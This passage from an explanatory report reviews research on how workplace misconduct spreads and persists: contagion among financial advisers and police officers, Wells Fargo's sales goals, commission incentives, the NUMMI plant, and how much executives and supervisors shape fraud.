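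Weak internal controls at a branch could also explain the result. Advisers from the target firm usually move into the acquirer's branches, where the acquirer's controls probably remain in force. The acquirer's own advisers therefore get new colleagues but keep their old controls. If weak controls explained the result, the effect should be much smaller for the acquirer's advisers, but the estimate for them was slightly larger. That estimate is imprecise, however, so the effect for them could still be considerably smaller. A more reassuring comparison, between branches of the same firm in the same county, gave an estimate of 0.399, so differences between cities are unlikely to be the cause.

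The effect was also stronger between similar people. Meeting a group with an above-average misconduct rate raised an adviser's odds of misconduct by about 28 percent if none of the offenders was within five years of the adviser's age, and by about 52 percent if at least one was. The increase was about 21 percent if none of the offenders shared the adviser's ethnicity, which the researchers inferred from surnames, and about 51 percent if at least one did. These differences are only marginally significant in the draft, but weak internal controls don't easily explain them, because they would presumably affect everyone in the branch. The differences suggest that misconduct spreads through personal contact, but they don't show whether colleagues pass on techniques or norms.

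About one in eight of the target firms' advisers left around the time of the merger and never joined the combined branch. Dimmock and colleagues worked out which coworkers these advisers would have met if they had stayed. Those coworkers' records had practically no relation to the leavers' later misconduct, as one would expect if misconduct spreads only through contact, but there were too few leavers for this to be conclusive.

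### What preventing one case is worth

If misconduct is contagious, preventing one case also prevents the cases it would have caused. Economists measure this with a social multiplier, the total number of cases that result from each original one, counting the original. Research Live's *Viral actions* reports a multiplier of 1.59 from the published study, and Dimmock and Gerken also write that each case leads to 0.59 more. A firm that prevents 100 cases by not hiring the offenders would therefore prevent 159 in total.

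The multiplier of 1.59 equals 1 ÷ (1 − 0.37), the total number of cases that result from one original case, including the original, if each case directly causes 0.37 others. The 100 original cases lead to 37 more, which lead to about 14, then 5, and so on, for a total of 59 additional cases. In the earlier example of Firm A and Firm B, a multiplier of 3 turned a two-point difference into six points. A multiplier of 1.59 would turn it into only 3.2 points.

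The multiplier of 1.59 is less certain than the 37 percent increase in risk it seems to be based on. Raising a colleague's small risk by 37 percent adds far fewer than 0.37 offenses. If each colleague's risk rises by 0.6 percentage points over three years, as in the draft's linear model, one offender would need about 60 new colleagues to cause 0.37 cases directly. The average merger in the draft mixed 312 advisers across 12 branches, or 26 per branch. An offender would need fewer colleagues if the influence lasted longer than three years, but the multiplier could be well below 1.59 in a small office.

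A dismissal can come too late to stop misconduct from spreading. Suppose 100 advisers have each committed one offense, and their firm dismisses them only after their colleagues have picked up the practice. The dismissals prevent any further offenses those 100 advisers would have committed at the firm. But many of the 59 additional cases may still occur, because the colleagues have already learned the practice and can pass it on to later recruits. The dismissed advisers may also influence new coworkers elsewhere, as former Stratton Oakmont advisers seem to have done.

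The dismissals might still prevent some of the 59 cases by frightening coworkers, but Dimmock and colleagues did not test this. Their estimate is about the same over five years as over three, so the influence does not seem to fade quickly. However, many of the original offenders may still have been working in those branches.

### Conflicting evidence from the police

Researchers have also looked for contagion in police forces, with mixed results. Quispe-Torreblanca and Stewart studied about 35,000 officers and staff of London's Metropolitan Police from 2011 to 2014, using the changes in a group's misconduct record when officers switched groups. They found that a 10 percent increase in earlier misconduct among an officer's peers raised the officer's later misconduct by 8 percent. PBS's *Study finds misconduct spreads among police officers like contagion* gives the example of adding one officer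 accused of misconduct to a group of ten, and reports that the effect is on misconduct over the next three months.

In Chicago, officers named in excessive-force complaints were more likely to work with colleagues with a history of such complaints, according to *Police officers' exposure to peers accused of misconduct shapes their subsequent behavior* (2019). This is weaker evidence that misconduct spreads, because officers prone to violence may seek each other out or work in the same dangerous districts.

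*Is Police Misconduct Contagious?* (Simpson and Kirk, 2022) found no convincing sign of contagion in Dallas. The study used records of more than 1.1 million emergency calls in 2013 and 2014 to work out which of 3,475 officers had worked together each day. An officer's exposure rose with every call shared with a colleague who committed an offense that day, if the department later punished the offense. Exposure then declined by 5 percent a day, halving in about two weeks. Each additional unit of exposure was associated with a 19 percent lower risk of misconduct, but the estimate is uncertain, ranging from a fall of about 41 percent to a rise of about 11 percent.

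The studies of advisers, London and Dallas differ in almost every respect:

| | Financial advisers | London police | Dallas police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who counts as a coworker | Advisers from the other firm in a combined branch | People with the same line manager | Officers who answer the same call |
| What changes the coworkers | Mergers | Officers switching groups | Daily assignment to calls |
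| Measure of misconduct | Substantiated customer complaints | Accusations | Punished offenses, mostly administrative |
| Result | 37% higher risk | 8% more misconduct for 10% more among peers | No clear effect |

Simpson and Kirk left crimes such as assault and fraud out of their analysis because these made up only 51 of the 2,703 punished acts in the Dallas records from 2010 to 2014. Common offenses included breaking the rules on sick leave and off-duty jobs. Colleagues at the scene of an emergency have little chance to teach each other how to abuse sick leave. Advisers in the same branch, by contrast, may sit near one another for years and sell similar products to similar clients.

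The Dallas measure also counts a colleague as deviant only on the day of an offense, so an officer with a long disciplinary record counts as a good influence on any day without one. Dimmock and colleagues, by contrast, used three years of the new coworkers' history. If officers learn from colleagues with a known reputation, the Dallas study could easily miss that effect.

The Dallas design does have advantages. Officers have little control over who joins them on a call, so friendships between similar people are less likely to distort the result. The study also includes officers with clean records, whereas the Chicago network, as Simpson and Kirk point out, was limited to officers named in complaints. Each London group has a single line manager, and a manager who starts reporting more offenses could make misconduct appear to spread. The Dallas result is good evidence that brief contact does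 not spread minor rule-breaking, but we can infer little from it about fraud in a shared office.

Simpson and Kirk found that differences between individual officers mattered more. After accounting for the observed characteristics of officers and the neighborhoods they patrolled, they estimated that the remaining differences in risk ranged from 20 percent lower to 75 percent higher. Some of this could reflect unrecorded differences in shifts or duties. They conclude that dismissing repeat offenders may work regardless of their connections.

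If misconduct spreads between coworkers, dismissing problem officers would prevent more of it, at least when they are dismissed early. Simpson and Kirk report that Sierra-Arévalo and Papachristos, replying to Chalfin and Kaplan, calculated notably larger reductions in misconduct if problem officers also influence their colleagues. If the advisers' multiplier of 1.59 applied to the Chicago police, which nobody has shown, Chalfin and Kaplan's 6 percent reduction in force complaints would become about 9.5 percent. That figure assumes the officers had not influenced anyone before they were removed, but the simulation removes them after 18 months on the job.

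## Sales targets and pay that outlast the staff

A sales target can produce the same misconduct in employees who have never met, whereas misconduct that spreads between coworkers requires some chain of contact. Management sets a goal that most employees can't reach honestly, and some of them cheat. Supervisors check how much people sell more closely than how they sell it, so most of the cheats keep their jobs while honest colleagues who fall short lose theirs. When the company catches a cheat, it gives the replacement the same goal.

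Suppose that of every 100 people a bank recruits, 20 can meet its sales target honestly, 10 will cheat to meet it, and 70 will fall short. Each year 20 percent of the staff leave for ordinary reasons. The bank also dismisses 20 percent of those who fall short, but it catches and dismisses only 2 percent of the cheats. Cheats then settle at about 14 percent of the staff, compared with 10 percent of recruits, even though nobody has changed character or influenced anyone else. If the bank replaced every cheat at once with recruits from the same pool, the share would drop to about 1 percent but climb back above 8 percent within three years. The share might rise faster in practice, because fear of dismissal can also push honest employees into cheating.

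### Wells Fargo's sales goals

At Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, the branch division (the Community Bank) concentrated on "cross-selling," or selling more products to existing customers. Thousands of employees met their goals by opening accounts and ordering cards that customers had not asked for. After the scandal became national news in 2016, the board members outside management hired a law firm, which conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents. The resulting *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) names the sales goals and the pressure to meet them as the root cause.

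The division's leaders called their sales plans "50/50" plans because they expected only half of the regions to meet them. Managers ranked branches and employees against one another, and in some areas held several calls a day to check on sales. Each year's goals were higher than the previous year's sales, which included many accounts that customers did not want. A banker who opened false accounts one year therefore helped raise the next year's goal for everyone, including the person who replaced him if he was caught.

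The last of the three measures that the directors' consultants tracked is the funding rate, the share of new checking and savings accounts into which the customer put more than a trivial sum. Customers may leave an account empty for many reasons, but a falling rate suggests that bankers were opening accounts that customers didn't want.

| Measure | Early figure | Worst figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
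| Allegations of sales misconduct per quarter | 288 (spring 2007) | 1,469 (late 2013) | 958 (early 2016) |
| Resulting dismissals and resignations per quarter | 61 (spring 2007) | 447 (late 2013) | 162 (early 2016) |
| Funding rate | About 90% (2005) | Below 80% (2012) | Above 95% (2016) |

Cases increased partly because the bank grew, but allegations per employee also nearly tripled between 2007 and 2013, and dismissals and resignations per employee quadrupled. The directors conclude that misconduct rose and the quality of accounts fell as the goals became harder to meet.

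Meanwhile, annual turnover in the division was at least 30 percent from 2011 to 2015, and it reached 41 percent in the year to October 2012. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, put it at about 35 percent in its *Notice of Charges for Orders of Prohibition*, filed against five former executives in January 2020. If 35 percent of employees had left at random each year, only about 12 percent of the original staff would have remained after five years. The true share was probably higher, since new employees tend to leave soonest. But by the OCC's account the problem lasted at least 14 years, so most of the people cheating at the end are unlikely to have been there when it began.

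High turnover was partly normal for this kind of work. Annual turnover among Wells Fargo's tellers was 33 percent, compared with 28 percent at other financial companies, according to an internal comparison that the bank's directors cite. One witness said Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the division from 2007, believed there would always be people willing to work in the branches.

The bank's January sales campaign comes closer to a test of the goals themselves. From 2003, the division set higher daily targets in January than in the rest of the year. In every year from 2008, the January funding rate was below the monthly average. The staff, managers and controls were essentially the same in January as in December, so the higher targets are a likely cause. However, bankers also held back December accounts to count them in January, and customers may have less money to deposit after Christmas.

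Regional managers made a difference too. Shelley Freeman, whom witnesses described as an aggressive sales manager, ran the Los Angeles region until 2009 and then moved to Florida. The funding rate in Los Angeles was below the division's average under her and consistently above it after she left. In Florida it had fallen to about 71 percent by September 2012, compared with 77 percent for the whole division. Freeman herself seems to have affected the rate, although Florida's branches had come from another bank, Wachovia, and may already have been different.

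A better manager could not solve the problem while the sales goals stayed in place. Lisa Stevens took over California in 2009 and the whole West Coast in 2010. She repeatedly urged the division's leaders to change the goals, but they saw such complaints as an excuse for poor management. Her region still had more than its share of violations, which the directors attribute partly to the sales culture she inherited and partly to the growth her superiors kept demanding.

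### How management explained the dismissals

Between January 2011 and March 2016, Wells Fargo dismissed about 5,300 employees for sales misconduct, roughly 1 percent of the division's staff each year. John Stumpf, the chief executive, took this as good news because it seemed to mean that 99 percent were behaving properly. In May 2015 he wrote to Tim Sloan, who later succeeded him, "This is not systemic." The directors found that the division's leaders habitually blamed individual wrongdoers and poor local managers without asking what had led so many people to do the same thing.

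The 1 percent figure understated even the share of known offenders, because it covered a single year. If about 1 percent of the staff lost their jobs for cheating each year while about 35 percent left for any reason, then roughly 3 percent of the people who worked in the branches eventually lost their jobs for cheating. The figure also left out anyone the bank hadn't caught. The bank had little automated monitoring before about 2012, so it relied on complaints from customers and coworkers.

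The monitoring that followed caught very few people, according to the OCC. About 30,000 employees a month showed signs of moving customers' money between accounts to make new accounts look funded. From July 2014, the monitoring team referred only the most extreme 0.01 percent of them for investigation, or about three people a month. Many of the 30,000 may have had innocent explanations, but nobody could tell without investigating them.

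The bank's head of investigations testified that a supervisor was almost certain to know when an employee missed a goal, while an employee who opened an unauthorized account had little chance of being caught. From 2011 to the third quarter of 2016, the bank dismissed about 8,520 people for poor sales performance, compared with the 5,300 it dismissed for misconduct over a slightly shorter period. One employee wrote to senior executives in 2012 that management had raised the goals to the "must cheat to achieve" level.

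In a 2004 memo, an internal investigator at Wells Fargo reported that cases of employees manipulating sales had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 in 2004, and that employees nearly always said they did it to keep their jobs. The investigator recommended that the bank stop threatening to dismiss people who missed their goals. Two witnesses told the bank's directors that the division's personnel office gave an instruction to that effect in about 2013 or 2014, but the OCC maintains that the bank ruled out these dismissals only after it abolished the goals in 2016.

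The OCC's account is a set of charges, and the executives contested parts of it. Tolstedt settled in 2023 for a $17 million penalty and an industry ban (OCC, 2023). In decisions against three others, the OCC (2025) found that thousands of employees had committed misconduct under pressure to meet unreasonable goals, far fewer than the "hundreds of thousands" in the original charges. All three cases were settled later that year, two for a total of $150,000 and the last for $0, according to American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*.

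In a $3 billion settlement in 2020, Wells Fargo admitted that onerous sales goals and pressure from managers had led thousands of employees to break the law. It also admitted that the division's top managers had known of the practices as early as 2002 and had blamed individuals instead of the sales model, according to the Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion*.

### New leaders and the end of the goals

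Stumpf became chief executive in 2007 and kept the emphasis on cross-selling that his predecessor, Richard Kovacevich, had brought to Wells Fargo. Recorded misconduct continued to rise for six years after he took over. However, Tolstedt had run the regional branches since 2002, so the change of chief executive replaced only some of the people who set the goals.

In 2016, the bank replaced two senior leaders and abolished its branch sales goals within three months. Tolstedt left the division at the end of July, and Mary Mack, who had run the bank's brokerage business, replaced her. On September 8, the bank agreed to pay $185 million in penalties. Five days later, it announced that it would end product sales goals in its branches, effective October 1. Stumpf resigned on October 12 and Sloan took over. The bank also introduced a pay plan that gave branch employees a higher base salary and tied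 bonuses to customer service.

The board later punished senior managers as well as branch staff. In February 2017, it dismissed four of the division's officers, including Freeman and the head of the Arizona region, whose methods Tolstedt had held up as a model. These four and other senior leaders, including Stumpf and Tolstedt, lost more than $180 million in pay in total.

Sloan had worked at Wells Fargo for many years. InvestmentNews' *Ex-Wells Fargo leaders face $59 million in fines over scandals* notes that Charlie Scharf, an outsider, took over as chief executive in October 2019. In 2018, the Federal Reserve had ordered the bank to improve its governance and risk management, and barred it from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017. The Federal Reserve lifted this cap in June 2025 and ended the order on March 5, 2026, after two outside reviews of the improvements (Federal Reserve,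 2026). Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Free of Consent Orders for First Time in 15 Years* (2026) reports that this left the bank without a public consent order for the first time in at least 15 years.

Scharf was still chief executive in September 2026, when the bank chose Scott Powell as its next chief risk officer. Scharf had hired Powell to help fix the bank's regulatory problems, according to *Latest leadership shuffle shows Wells Fargo is in new phase* (Wack, 2026). The bank had abolished the sales goals three years before Scharf arrived, so he should not be credited with ending the false accounts. The order concerned the quality of the bank's management and controls, and regulators may keep such an order in force long after the original misconduct has stopped, so it is not evidence that the false accounts continued until 2026.

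### Too many changes at once

Recorded misconduct began to fall almost three years before the bank abolished its goals. The division reduced its goals modestly for 2013, though the directors judged that they were still unachievable. In October and December of that year, the *Los Angeles Times* published articles about the pressure on branch staff. The bank then devoted more people and attention to the problem, lowered the goals again and gave more weight to customer service in its performance ratings. Any of these changes could have reduced misconduct, and no comparable group of branches kept the old goals and avoided the publicity and scrutiny.

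The number of cases also depends on how hard the bank looked for them. The OCC alleges that the division paused its automated monitoring from December 2013 to about July 2014 to limit the number of dismissals. Recorded dismissals peaked in the last quarter of 2013, so some of the later decline may reflect weaker detection. But the newspaper articles probably made customers and employees more likely to report misconduct, which would have hidden part of any real improvement.

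The funding rate does not depend on investigators, but employees could manipulate it. By the end of 2013 it affected bankers' pay, which gave them another reason to move a customer's money into a new account without permission. But the consultants found that the number of accounts showing signs of such transfers fell steadily from late 2013 to July 2015, while the funding rate rose, so faked deposits probably don't explain the improvement. The rate still measures quality rather than honesty, since a banker can persuade customers to fund accounts they don't need.

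It is also unclear how much pay mattered compared with the fear of dismissal. In early 2012, a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn an extra $250 a quarter, and one who made 13 could earn $800. The directors' lawyers reviewed 1,341 files on employees who had left after investigations. These employees often mentioned pressure and goals but seldom bonuses. However, people accused of fraud have a reason to blame pressure instead of greed, and the lawyers deliberately chose more files on managers than a random sample would have included. Still, the directors concluded from this and other evidence that bonuses were a secondary cause.

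A cleaner test is to study employees whose pay changed for reasons they did not control.

### Changing the pay and keeping the adviser

Egan and colleagues found more advisers with misconduct records at firms that charge commissions, but such firms may attract people who are already willing to mislead clients. Patel (2019), in *Do Commissions Cause Investment Adviser Misconduct?*, addresses this by studying advisers who gained or lost eligibility for commissions because their firm merged with another. The sample covers 141 mergers and 61,223 advisers, observed for up to six years around each merger.

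An adviser in the study can earn commissions only if the firm allows them and the adviser is registered as a broker, which requires separate exams. When a firm that forbids commissions merges with one that allows them, its registered brokers can start earning them, while their colleagues without the registration still cannot. Both groups go through the same merger and come under the same new management.

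Patel's method is a triple comparison, an extension of difference-in-differences. It compares misconduct before and after a merger, advisers with and without the broker registration, and mergers that change the commission policy with mergers that don't. The following invented figures show the change in monthly misconduct cases per 10,000 advisers:

| Type of merger | Registered brokers | Other advisers | Difference |
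|---|---|---|---|
| Firm begins to allow commissions | +4 | +1 | +3 |
| Commission policy stays the same | +2 | +1 | +1 |

In the first merger, misconduct rises by three more cases among registered brokers than among their colleagues. Part of that difference could arise because mergers affect brokers differently, for example by giving them new products to sell. The second merger suggests that this explains one of the three cases and that commissions explain the other two.

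Patel estimates two extra cases a month per 10,000 advisers, a 33 percent increase. That adds about 0.24 percentage points to an adviser's yearly risk. Firms and courts did not dismiss more complaints, so the increase probably isn't due to clients becoming quicker to complain. The effect came mainly from advisers who gained access to commissions, and less from any improvement among those who lost it. If that pattern is real, abolishing a harmful pay scheme may not quickly undo its effects.

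The effect of commissions varied widely between places. In areas with relatively few advisers, or with a lot of household income for each adviser, commissions added more than 5.7 cases a month per 10,000 advisers. In more competitive areas, Patel found no overall increase in misconduct, and allegations that advisers had misled clients fell. One explanation is that an adviser with many rivals has more to gain from a reputation for giving good information. The effect of commissions on misconduct was also clearer among less experienced advisers. The same pay scheme can therefore lead to different conduct depending on the market and the person, which the simple additive model does not allow for.

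Patel's data show whether advisers could earn commissions, but not how much they earned. The mergers come from the list that Dimmock and colleagues compiled to study contagion, so many advisers got new coworkers and new pay arrangements at the same time. Comparing advisers with and without the broker registration removes the coworkers' influence only if that influence was equally strong in both groups. It may have been stronger for registered brokers, who could have learned sales techniques from new colleagues who already earned commissions.

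The paper is also a 2019 working paper, which became Patel's doctoral dissertation in 2020, and some of its figures are hard to reconcile. It reports 2.5 extra cases of misleading clients but only two extra cases of misconduct in total, which is possible only if other kinds of misconduct fell. The direction of the result is more reliable than its size. *The Effect of Advisors' Incentives* offers some support from a related setting. When advisers' incentives changed, their clients moved money into the funds the advisers preferred, although this is biased advice and not necessarily misconduct.

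### A car plant that rehired its workers

A factory in Fremont, California, changed as an institution but kept many of its people. General Motors closed the assembly plant in 1982 after years of conflict with the workforce. In 1984 it reopened as New United Motor Manufacturing, Inc. (NUMMI), a joint venture that Toyota managed. About 85 percent of NUMMI's first production workers had worked at the old plant, and the same union represented them.

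Accounts of the plant put absenteeism at about 20 percent under GM and 2 to 4 percent under Toyota. The union had thousands of unresolved grievances before the closure and far fewer afterward. Quality also improved. *The Machine That Changed the World* (Womack, Jones and Roos, 1990), an international study of car making, reports 45 assembly defects per 100 cars at NUMMI. This matched Toyota's Takaoka plant in Japan and was a third of the 135 at a GM plant in Framingham, Massachusetts.

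GM had put keeping the production line moving first, even when workers could see defects. Toyota organized the workers into small teams and let any of them stop the line to fix a problem. Management also promised to avoid layoffs where it could. The plant's improvement suggests that its earlier problems did not come mainly from a bad workforce.

However, NUMMI changed more than the system. It brought in new managers and a new car model, and it began with far fewer workers than GM had employed, so the people who returned may have been more reliable than those who didn't. The returning workers had also seen the plant close, and many had spent up to two years out of work. Fear of losing another job could have reduced absences under almost any management.

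The workers' earlier conduct also did not involve fraud, which is harder to detect than absence. A supervisor immediately notices when a worker is missing from the line, but a false bank account can go unnoticed for months, and the employee who opened it gets credit for a sale.

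## What changes when managers are replaced

Some of the improvement at NUMMI may have been due to its new managers. A manager is also part of everyone else's workplace. In the additive model, replacing a clerk changes one person effect, but replacing a branch manager may also change the workplace effect for everyone there.

Managers influence conduct partly through whom they hire and promote. They also set targets and bonuses and decide what happens to employees who get caught, which other employees notice. Staff may also copy a manager's behavior, an idea known as "tone at the top," though the evidence for this is mixed. *Why Financial Executives Do Bad Things* (Rose, Rose, Suh and colleagues) found that a bad tone from the chief financial officer (CFO) did not make executives more likely to slide from minor indiscretions into false reporting. But auditors who judged the same situations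 rated the risk of fraud higher when the CFO's tone was bad.

A new chief executive inherits the company's contracts, its customers and most of its staff. *Criminal employees and financial reporting* reports that firms with more employees who had criminal records published earnings that were less useful for predicting the future, even after accounting for the chief executive's own record. Middle managers usually stay too. Strategic Finance's *Tone at the top vs tune in the middle* argues that if employees take their cues from their immediate supervisor, trying to change the chief executive's attitudes is unlikely to reduce fraud.

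### Chief executives who backdated their options

A stock option gives an executive the right to buy shares at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day of the grant. Suppose a company grants options on June 30, when its shares cost $15, but records the date as June 3, when they cost $10. The executive gains $5 a share at the shareholders' expense. Many American executives secretly benefited from such backdating in the 1990s and early 2000s.

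Biggerstaff, Cicero and Puckett (2015), in *Suspect CEOs, Unethical Culture, and Corporate Misbehavior*, used backdating to identify dishonest chief executives without relying on court convictions. Because about one grant in 20 falls on the best day of the month by chance, they called a chief executive "suspect" only if at least 30 percent of the person's option grants and exercises looked backdated. This rule picked out 249 people between 1992 and 2009, about five times as many as chance would produce. Roughly 50 of them may therefore have just been lucky, and including them would make the differences between suspects and other chief executives look smaller than they are.

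The fraud rate was 8.82 percent at firms run by suspects and 2.94 percent at firms of similar size in the same industries. Suspects' firms were also 14.55 percent more likely to meet or narrowly beat analysts' earnings forecasts. Many honest companies do this too, but a company about to miss a forecast by one cent has a reason to adjust its accounts.

These differences could arise because badly governed firms tolerate both backdating and fraud, whoever is in charge. To test this, Biggerstaff and colleagues compared firms where suspects took over with similar firms that also changed chief executives, using a difference-in-differences design. Signs of manipulated earnings increased after the suspects arrived, and so did acquisitions, which can make accounts easier to manipulate. This test probably relies on far fewer people than the 249. An early draft, *Unethical Executives and Corporate Misbehavior*,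 had usable data for the arrivals of only 44 suspect chief executives and 39 suspect CFOs.

The increases occurred mainly at firms that hired the suspect CEO from outside. A 2013 version of the paper, *Unethical Culture, Suspect CEOs and Corporate Misbehavior*, attributed this to boards knowing too little about outside candidates to screen out dishonest ones. By 2015 the researchers emphasized that outsiders have more freedom to reshape a firm, which would explain why a dishonest leader can change so much. Some boards may also have wanted faster growth and chosen someone who would not be too careful about how to achieve it, in which case the board deserves part of the blame.

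When share prices fell in the early 2000s, firms that had hired suspects from outside were 25.4 percent more likely to suffer a severe decline, and their chief executives were significantly more likely to lose their jobs. The tests around arrivals don't show whether the firms became more honest after these chief executives left. Biggerstaff and colleagues did not yet have reliable departure dates in the early draft. The effect of an arrival may not reverse when the chief executive leaves, because he or she may have appointed like-minded colleagues and changed how the firm pays them.

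### Private conduct and company culture

Leaders' character can also be measured by their lives outside work. Davidson, Dey and Smith (2014), in *Executives' 'Off-the-Job' Behavior, Corporate Culture, and Financial Reporting Risk*, examined executives' legal infractions and ownership of luxury goods. Executives with a legal record were more likely to commit fraud. Those who owned luxury goods were not, but when the chief executive owned them, other insiders were more likely to commit fraud and serious accidental errors in the accounts were more common.

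These risks rose during the chief executive's tenure. Over the same period, such firms were more likely to appoint a CFO with similar tastes, give executives stronger financial reasons to misreport, and weaken the board's monitoring. This pattern is consistent with leaders changing a firm gradually through appointments and pay. If so, a successor would take over a firm whose CFO, bonuses and board still reflect the old leader's choices. But fast growth may both enrich a company's leaders and outpace its controls, so luxury goods could reflect the firm's circumstances instead of the leader's character.

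Liu (2016), in *Corruption Culture and Corporate Misconduct*, tried to separate the kind of people a firm attracts from the firm's effect on them. He used the cultural backgrounds of executives and directors to estimate each firm's tolerance of corruption. Firms with a high score were more likely to commit accounting fraud, backdate options and trade opportunistically on inside knowledge. Liu found signs that such firms both select people with similar attitudes and influence individuals directly. If both are true, a new leader from a cleaner firm may adapt to the old culture before changing it. But cultural background is only a crude guide to a person's honesty, so the measure is more informative about averages across many firms than about any one firm.

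### Branch supervisors

Most employees deal with a supervisor far more often than with the chief executive. Kowaleski and colleagues studied 137,122 supervisors at 13,644 financial advisory firms from 2007 to 2017. They counted employees as supervisors if they had passed FINRA's general exam for managers, and they treated all of a firm's employees in one city as a branch. In an average year, 1.0 percent of a branch's employees had a new misconduct disclosure. Just over half of the supervisors changed firms during the period, so the researchers could use the mover method.

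They compared how much of the variation in branch misconduct a statistical model explains when it includes a fixed effect for each supervisor or each firm. Supervisors added 16 percentage points and firms added 7, a ratio of 2.3. The published version, *The Effect of Supervisors on Employee Misconduct* (2024), describes supervisors as explaining twice as much as firms. The draft gives the ratio under many different conditions:

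| Comparison | Variation explained by supervisors, relative to firms |
|---|---|
| Main estimate for misconduct | 2.3 |
| Leaving out supervisors' own offenses | 1.4 |
| Separate fixed effect for each firm in each year | About 1.0 |
| Branches over 500 miles from headquarters | Over 9.5 |
| Branches closer to headquarters | 1.7 |
| Number of employees at the branch, instead of misconduct | 0.71 |

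Supervisors may have more freedom where headquarters finds it harder to watch them, which would explain the difference between distant and nearby branches. The ratio falls to about 1.0 with yearly fixed effects because these also capture changes in a firm's pay, controls and management. The supervisors' own contribution stays at 16 points.

These ratios probably overstate the importance of supervisors, because there are ten times as many supervisors as firms and every fixed effect picks up some chance variation. If 100 identical supervisors each had two years of records that differed only by luck, a model with a separate term for each supervisor would still appear to explain about half of the variation. Misconduct rates are especially prone to this problem because the median branch has four employees, so a single case raises its rate from zero to 25 percent. Kowaleski and colleagues repeated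 the analysis after randomly dropping half of the supervisors and still got an average ratio of 2.02, but that leaves several times as many supervisors as firms. The lower ratio for branch size is somewhat reassuring, although luck affects a branch's size much less than its misconduct rate.

Kowaleski and colleagues' comparison of branches before and after a new supervisor arrived is easier to interpret. They grouped the new supervisors by whether misconduct at their previous branch had been above or below the median. Misconduct rose after supervisors from high-misconduct branches arrived and did not rise in the same way after the others arrived. The changes in the two groups differed by 0.1 percentage points, or a tenth of the average rate. This difference is modest, but the true effect may be larger because some supervisors with bad records had been unlucky and some with good records had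 been lucky. In both groups, misconduct was already increasing before the old supervisor left, partly because misconduct is a reason for replacing a supervisor.

Much of a supervisor's influence seems to come from choosing staff. Differences between supervisors explained six times as much of the variation in the share of new hires with misconduct records as differences between firms did, and 8.5 times as much of the variation in the share of leavers with such records. Once the researchers accounted for the supervisor, the estimated effect of a branch's share of past offenders on new misconduct fell by more than two thirds. Some of the repeat offending among advisers may therefore depend on who manages them.

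Training may matter too. In 2010, the weight of rules and ethics on an exam that many supervisors take fell from 80 percent to 50 percent. Within the same firm and year, branches had less misconduct if their supervisor had passed the old version rather than the new one. Supervisors who took the old exam had longer careers, but the difference remained after accounting for experience.

### Banks that repeated their losses

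The clearest evidence that an organization's behavior can outlast its leader comes from banking. In 1998, Russia defaulted on part of its debt and several hedge funds suffered heavy losses. Within two months, banks such as Citigroup and Chase Manhattan lost about half their market value. A bank might learn from this and take fewer risks, or it might keep the same business and suffer again in the next crisis.

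In *This Time Is the Same*, Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz (2012) found that American banks whose shares performed worst in 1998 also tended to perform worst in the financial crisis that began in 2007, and were more likely to fail. A bank's performance in 1998 mattered as much for its later losses as its leverage (its borrowing relative to its own capital) just before that crisis.

Fahlenbrach and colleagues tested whether the same banks did badly in both crises because the same reckless chief executives ran them, and concluded that keeping the same chief executive did not explain the result. The pattern also held for banks that had new leaders or had gone through mergers, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Bank Performance in 1998 Explains Performance during the Recent Crisis*. The banks that did badly in both crises had relied more on short-term funding,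 borrowed more and grown faster. Freeman News' *Research Notes* (2012) gives two possible reasons for the persistence, a bank's attitude to risk and its business model, and the results fit either or both.

This study measures risk-taking, not misconduct. Heavy short-term borrowing is usually legal, and investors may reward it for years, so a new chief executive has less reason to stop it than to stop a fraud that regulators have exposed. The study is more relevant to misconduct that comes from a profitable business model, such as the cross-selling that continued at Wells Fargo when Stumpf succeeded Kovacevich. Even there, persistence doesn't prove that leaders are powerless, because a board that is happy with a risky business will probably choose a successor who intends to continue it.

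### Do managers carry a style between firms?

Economists disagree about how much an individual manager changes a company. In *Managing with Style*, Bertrand and Schoar (2003) followed executives who worked at more than one large firm and found that they carried a recognizable style from one employer to the next in policies such as investment, debt and dividends. Executives whose first firm borrowed unusually heavily, for example, tended to borrow heavily at the second.

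However, boards choose their executives and may already know what they want. Suppose a board decides to reduce the company's debt and hires someone known for doing that. Debt then falls, as it did at the executive's previous firm. The executive may be good at cutting debt, but the board made the decision and could have hired someone else to carry it out.

Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, studied changes of chief executive that boards had not chosen to make, such as those after deaths, health problems and normal retirements. Company policies changed no more than usual after these departures but more than usual after others, which suggests that new leaders make the most difference when the board already wants a change. But a board that loses a leader it liked may look for someone similar, and then little would change even if leaders matter a great deal.

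The argument may apply differently to misconduct, because a board can openly hire someone to cut debt but is unlikely to openly seek someone to falsify accounts. It could still hire a manager for rapid growth and ask little about how the growth is achieved. Kowaleski and colleagues dealt with part of the problem by studying supervisors who changed firms after their branch closed. When the closed branch had no misconduct or customer complaints in the previous two years, supervisors still explained over 2.3 times as much variation as firms. When the researchers counted only moves to another state, to make sure that the branch was different, the ratio was 1.2. A closure forces a supervisor to leave but does not determine who hires the supervisor next, so firms that tolerate misconduct could still have attracted supervisors who also tolerate it.

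*Three Essays on Misconduct and Reporting Outcomes* (Kutter, 2022) extended this kind of analysis to corporate offenses. Kutter used 28,590 violations from 2000 to 2018, with penalties of about $57 billion, covering workplace safety, employment, the environment and finance. Fixed effects for chief executives accounted for at least 56 percent of the explained variation in the number of violations. These effects were stronger for nonfinancial offenses than for financial ones. More able chief executives, judged by the revenue or stock-market value they generated, had more nonfinancial violations. This remained true when Kutter excluded chief executives hired after a forced departure, when a board is most likely to want someone different.

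The CFO may matter more than the chief executive when accounts are falsified. Kutter and Katharina Weiß tracked chief executives and CFOs across firms from 1995 to 2016. Adding chief executives to the model explained another 3.8 percent of the variation in misreporting, while adding CFOs explained another 12.2 percent (3.6 and 9.4 percent after adjusting for the number of terms in the model). Biggerstaff and colleagues, in an early draft, also found stronger signs of manipulated earnings at firms with suspect CFOs than at firms with suspect chief executives. A board that replaces its chief executive after an accounting scandal but keeps the CFO may therefore have kept the more important person.

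### New leaders arrive with new rules

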